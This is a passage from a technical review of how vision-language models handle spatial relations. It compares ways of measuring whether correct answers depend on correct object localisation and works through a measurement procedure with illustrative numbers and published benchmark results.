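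The coordinates may not account for all of the left/right gain either, because the training descriptions also included relations between objects, such as a blanket behind a teddy bear, and so gave the model practice with relational language. On GQA, learning to give locations raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 45.2%, while all three tasks together raised it to 47.3%. Ranasinghe and colleagues did not break down the left/right gain by task.

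The comparison of points and boxes is more relevant to the gap. Training with each object's centre and training with its full box both gave 47.3% on GQA, so learning where an object's edges are did not improve the answers.

### How localisation can help without being required

A model can get the spatial relation between two objects right even when it misplaces their boxes. Suppose a cat and a laptop are each 200 pixels wide and their centres are 600 pixels apart horizontally. If a model predicts each box 150 pixels too far towards the other, each has an IoU of only 50 / 350 = 0.14 with the correct box, if the boxes are otherwise correct. Both boxes count as wrong, but their centres are still 300 pixels apart and in the correct order.

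Now suppose the centres are only 100 pixels apart and the model places each object 60 pixels too far towards the other. Each box has an IoU of 140 / 260 = 0.54 and passes the usual threshold, but the cat and the laptop have swapped places. Whether the answer is right therefore depends on the size of the errors relative to the distance between the objects, and good boxes are neither necessary nor sufficient for a right answer.

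Coordinate training can therefore help by reducing large errors that put an object on the wrong side, even if the boxes remain too loose to pass. It should help less once those errors are rare. That would fit MultihopSpatial's finding that rewarding good boxes did not improve the answers of Qwen3-VL-4B, which already drew boxes well.

Strengthening a model's position signal can also improve its answers without training it to draw boxes. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* used directions learned by its probes to amplify the position signal in every image token. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on COCO photographs rose from 60% to 82%, compared with 65% when random directions were amplified. Those figures use the best amplification strength for each question, which a real user could not know. With one strength chosen in advance using other questions, amplifying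 the position signal corrected 18 of 52 failures, while amplifying random directions corrected 9. The test is small, but it suggests that some wrong answers come from a position signal that is present but too weak.

Precise localisation should matter more for images and relations that are not in What'sUp. "Touching" can depend on a few pixels at the edge of each object, and "inside" depends on the boundaries of both objects. In a crowd of similar objects, a rough position may fit several candidates, and the deleted object's position can no longer be inferred from the object that remains. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for crowded scenes and three-dimensional relations.

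## A procedure for measuring the gap on one test set

Researchers have measured localisation in many ways, and the table compares nine cases. The fourth column shows whether they scored localisation on the same items as matching or answering.

| Model | Task | Localisation readout | Same items? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | VSR captions | Labels from its object detector | Yes | The labels are not LXMERT's own output |
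| LXMERT | Captions with a swapped position word | Probes on its image regions | No | The probes do not tie regions to the caption's nouns |
| CLIP and CLIPpy | Labels for ImageNet photographs | Best-matching name for each patch | No | CLIP's training never aligned patches with text |
| BLIP, CLIP and ALBEF | No match decisions recorded | Heat maps | No | The maps depend heavily on the method that makes them |
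| UpDn, OSCAR+ and others | GQA questions | Change in the answer after removing objects | Yes | A repeated guess counts as a failure |
| 37 generative models | MultihopSpatial questions | Box requested with the answer | Yes | Some models could barely write boxes |
| Six open models | MIMO-Bench questions | Choice of four boxes, or written coordinates | Yes | The two methods give very different gaps |
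| Seven open models | Questions about aerial images | Whether the boxes support the answer | Yes | One huge box can support every right answer |
| LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL | What'sUp relation questions | Box requested after erasing the object's tokens | Yes | Simple scenes, and only average scores |

The three cases marked "No" give no gap. The gaps from the other cases measure different things. LXMERT's 73% on VSR is the share of correct matches for which the detector's labels missed at least one object. The 59% average on MultihopSpatial is based on boxes with an IoU below 0.5, and the 57 to 73% on GQA is based on answers that failed a test of whether they depended on the relevant objects.

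The gap also depends on how many objects the model must locate. The VSR figure requires both the subject and the object, while MultihopSpatial requires only the object that answers the question. If a model locates each object 70% of the time, independently, it locates both 49% of the time. If correct matching is also independent of localisation, the gap would be 30% when one object is required and 51% when both are.

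A researcher can avoid these problems by making all the measurements on one test set:

1. Choose captions with checked boxes for both the subject and the object.
2. Have the model match the captions and locate the objects in separate runs.
3. Count the four combinations of right and wrong matches and locations.
4. Compare matching accuracy with and without correct location, using confidence intervals.
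5. Correct both accuracies for guessing.
6. Repeat the count at several IoU thresholds.
7. Repeat it with a second localisation readout.
8. Repeat the matching run without the images, and again with the objects removed.

### Choosing and scoring the items

VSR's paired captions are a good starting point because COCO has boxes for the objects and a language prior gives no advantage on complete pairs. The test should include smaller objects than VSR does, since very loose boxes can pass when the objects are large. For *MultihopSpatial*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) had three people check that each box fitted its target and that the question supported only one answer. Relational captions need the same checks, plus a rule about whose left and right the captions refer to.

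Getting the answer and the box in separate runs keeps the answer from influencing the box, and keeps any boxes drawn on the image from influencing the answer. Mundra and colleagues normally select the model's most probable token at each step, which keeps random variation out of comparisons between runs.

Unusable responses should be counted separately. In MIMO-Bench, "wrong location" covers both a box around the wrong plant and a response with no readable box, so readers cannot tell from the published figures how much of the gap comes from formatting.

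Extracting answers from free-form responses can also introduce errors. Guo and colleagues compared three language models at this task on 400 responses. On counting questions, the extracted answers agreed with human readings 68%, 83% and 96% of the time, so a poor choice of extractor could have caused many right answers to be marked wrong. Yes/no captions largely avoid this problem.

### A worked example

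Suppose a model judges 1,000 true/false captions and locates the objects in a separate run, with these invented results:

| Match | Location right | Location failed |
|---|---|---|
| right | 510 | 290 |
| wrong | 90 | 110 |

The model matches 800 captions correctly, and the location failed for 290 of them, so the gap is 36%. Its matching accuracy is 510/600 = 85% when the location is right and 290/400 = 72.5% when it failed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

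0.125 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 600 + 0.725 × 0.275 / 400) = 0.125 ± 0.052

or about 7 to 18 percentage points. This formula treats the captions as independent, which they are not if several share a photograph or an object type. A safer method is to draw whole groups of related captions at random, with replacement, and recalculate the difference thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results then gives the interval.

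Correcting for guessing lowers the two accuracies to 70% and 45%. Of the 400 captions without correct localisation, the model matched 290 correctly and 110 incorrectly. The 110 wrong matches imply that about 110 of the correct ones were lucky guesses, which leaves about 180 that guessing does not explain.

Some pictures may be harder for both tasks, so the 12.5-point difference doesn't show that the model used the locations. Comparing captions whose objects are similar in size and visibility would reduce this problem.

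### When the readout misses objects

Now suppose that the readout misses a quarter of the objects' true locations, perhaps because the model sometimes writes coordinates on the wrong scale. Suppose also that this happens equally often for right and wrong matches. The 510 and 90 are then only three quarters of the true numbers, which are 510/0.75 = 680 and 90/0.75 = 120. The corrected table is:

| Match | Location right | Location failed |
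|---|---|---|
| right | 680 | 120 |
| wrong | 120 | 80 |

Correct matches without correct localisation fall from 290 to 120, and the gap falls from 36% to 15%. Accuracy with correct localisation stays at 85%, but accuracy without it drops from 72.5% to 60%. After the correction for guessing, 40 correct matches without correct localisation remain unexplained, down from 180.

The faulty readout therefore made the gap look larger and the link between localisation and matching look weaker. If it had missed 36% of true localisations, this would explain the entire gap, because 510/0.64 is about 800.

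The miss rate has to come from a separate test. One option is to draw a box around each object in the image and ask the model for that box's coordinates. The model no longer has to find the object, so if it fails, it has trouble writing coordinates. This test won't detect other causes of misses, such as confusion over whether a box should include an object's hidden parts.

A readout can also pass an object that the model has not located, for instance because a loose box happens to overlap it. Let q be the share of true localisations that pass, f the share of failures that pass anyway, and o the observed pass rate. The true rate t is then

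t = (o − f) / (q − f)

The researcher applies this separately to right and wrong matches. In the example, o is 510/800 for the right matches. With q = 0.75 and f = 0.05, about 129 right matches lack correct localisation. A few false passes therefore change the result much less than the misses did.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Even if the miss rate is known exactly, the 95% interval for the corrected 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model might do no better than chance on those captions. If misses are more common in difficult pictures, where matches are also more often wrong, the same correction does not suit both groups.

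### Changing the threshold and the readout

If the gap shrinks quickly as the IoU threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1, many of the failed boxes were close to the right place. The scoring rule can matter even more than the threshold. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B's boxes matched only 10% of the annotated objects at an IoU of 0.5, but they supported 94% of its right answers under the more lenient centre rule.

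For a relational caption, the researcher can also check whether the predicted boxes are in the right order. For "The cat is to the left of the laptop", the researcher compares the horizontal positions of the two boxes' centres. How tightly the boxes fit the objects does not determine whether they pass this check.

The second readout should fail for different reasons from the first. Written coordinates pair well with a choice among marked boxes, or with pointing if the model has learned to point. If each readout misses a quarter of true localisations and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only about 6% of them. Failing both readouts is therefore much stronger evidence than failing one that the model did not locate the objects, though small objects may cause both to fail.

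The choice of readout can change which model's answers appear more closely connected with location, as well as the size of the gap. Mundra and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were 7 points more accurate when it chose the right box than when it chose a wrong one, and 15 points more accurate when it wrote the right coordinates. For InternVL3-14B, the differences were 11 and 3 points. The 3-point figure is uncertain, however, because InternVL3-14B wrote the right coordinates for only 11% of the questions.

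### Separating the explanations

Both extra matching runs should cover all 400 captions for which the model did not locate the object correctly, not just the 290 it matched correctly. Those 290 include lucky guesses, so accuracy on them would fall in any repeat of the test, regardless of what the researcher had removed.

The image-free run shows what the model can get right from the text. A variation is to show the image in parts and check whether the model answers before it has seen the part it needs. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports that 39% of right answers in its visual tests came before the model had received the required evidence. Those answers can't have depended on that evidence, though they may have drawn on other parts of the image.

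For the removal run, the researcher paints out both objects and scores the answers against the original labels. In a control run, the researcher paints out an equal area elsewhere in the photograph instead, to account for damage caused by the editing itself. Reich and Schultz cite evidence that changing a model's input reveals what it relies on more faithfully than attention or Grad-CAM does, though Reich and colleagues cite experiments in which UpDn's attention was also among the most faithful measures.

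It also helps to ask the model whether each removed object is still there. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu and colleagues kept only the images in which the model recognised the object before its removal but not afterwards. That filter suits a study of how models process visible objects, but here it would discard photographs whose surroundings lead the model to report a missing object, such as a laptop on a desk. Scene regularities have the most influence in those cases, so it is better to record the model's answer than to filter by it.

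Another run, with the positions of the two objects swapped, tests whether the model uses their arrangement. The table lists, for each explanation of a correct match without localisation, the result that would distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | Result that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Lucky guess | Accuracy on the items without correct location is at chance |
| Language prior | Accuracy stays above chance without the image |
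| Scene regularity | Accuracy is at chance without the image but above it with both objects painted out |
| Coarse layout | Answers flip when the objects trade places, and both readouts give the right order but loose boxes |
| Failed readout | Answers flip when the objects trade places, and the second readout locates both objects accurately |

Coarse layout and a failed readout are the hardest to tell apart, because the model uses the arrangement in both cases. The distance between the objects can help, because a model that represents the layout only coarsely should make more mistakes when the cat and the laptop are close together. A model that only outputs bad coordinates won't necessarily show this increase.

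Most models will probably show a mixture. Suppose that accuracy on the 400 captions is 72.5% with the full photograph, 52% without it and 65% with both objects painted out. The text alone is then enough for 2 of the model's 22.5 points above chance, and the surroundings are enough for another 13. These are upper estimates of how much the model relied on the text and surroundings, since it may have used the objects when they were visible.

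### Answering from the crop alone

In another design, the answer depends on the box. *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,623 questions about 80 scientific papers, with boxes around the paragraphs, tables or figures needed for each answer. The model being tested receives the correct page or pages and draws boxes around the evidence. A second model, always Qwen3.5-27B, then answers the question from the cropped regions alone.

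Across 14 models, the mean IoU of the boxes correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of the resulting answers. Yu and colleagues also had each model answer from the whole page. The table shows five of the models, with all figures in per cent.

| Model that drew the boxes | Mean IoU | Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from the crops | Model's own accuracy from the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 80.0 |
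| Ernie-5 | 14.6 | 22.1 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.6 | 41.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 36.0 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, trained on SciEGQA | 37.2 | 52.8 | 78.4 |

The high correlation is good evidence that better boxes contain more of what another model needs to answer. It doesn't show that the model that drew the boxes uses those regions when it answers the question itself. The correlation between mean IoU and a model's own accuracy when answering from the page is only 0.29, calculated from the published scores. Without InternVL3-38B, which was worst on both measures, it is −0.16.

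Kimi-K2.5 answered 80% of the questions correctly from the page, but its boxes were almost useless to the second model. Formatting may again be part of the reason, because a box written on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 1000 would count as valid but produce a crop too small to use. Yu and colleagues score such cases as wrong answers.

The results also show how much a threshold of 0.5 can exaggerate the gap. The trained GLM model's boxes reached that threshold for only 27% of the questions, yet the second model answered 53% of all the questions correctly when it was given only the boxed parts of the page. At least 49% of those correct answers therefore came from boxes below the threshold. Many of these boxes must have contained enough evidence, unless the second model could guess an unusually large number of answers from the questions alone.

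Qwen3.5-27B is especially informative because it both drew boxes and answered the questions. It was right on 69.7% of the questions when it saw the whole page, 51.3% when it saw only its own crops and 77.0% when it saw the correct regions. It must therefore have been right from the page but wrong from its own crops on at least 18% of all questions, or at least 26% of those it got right from the page. This measures the gap by whether the boxes contain enough to answer the question instead of by how well they overlap the correct ones.

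A similar test could work for relational captions, but cropping a cat and a laptop separately would lose their arrangement. The researcher could instead black out everything outside the model's two boxes and ask the same model to judge the caption again.
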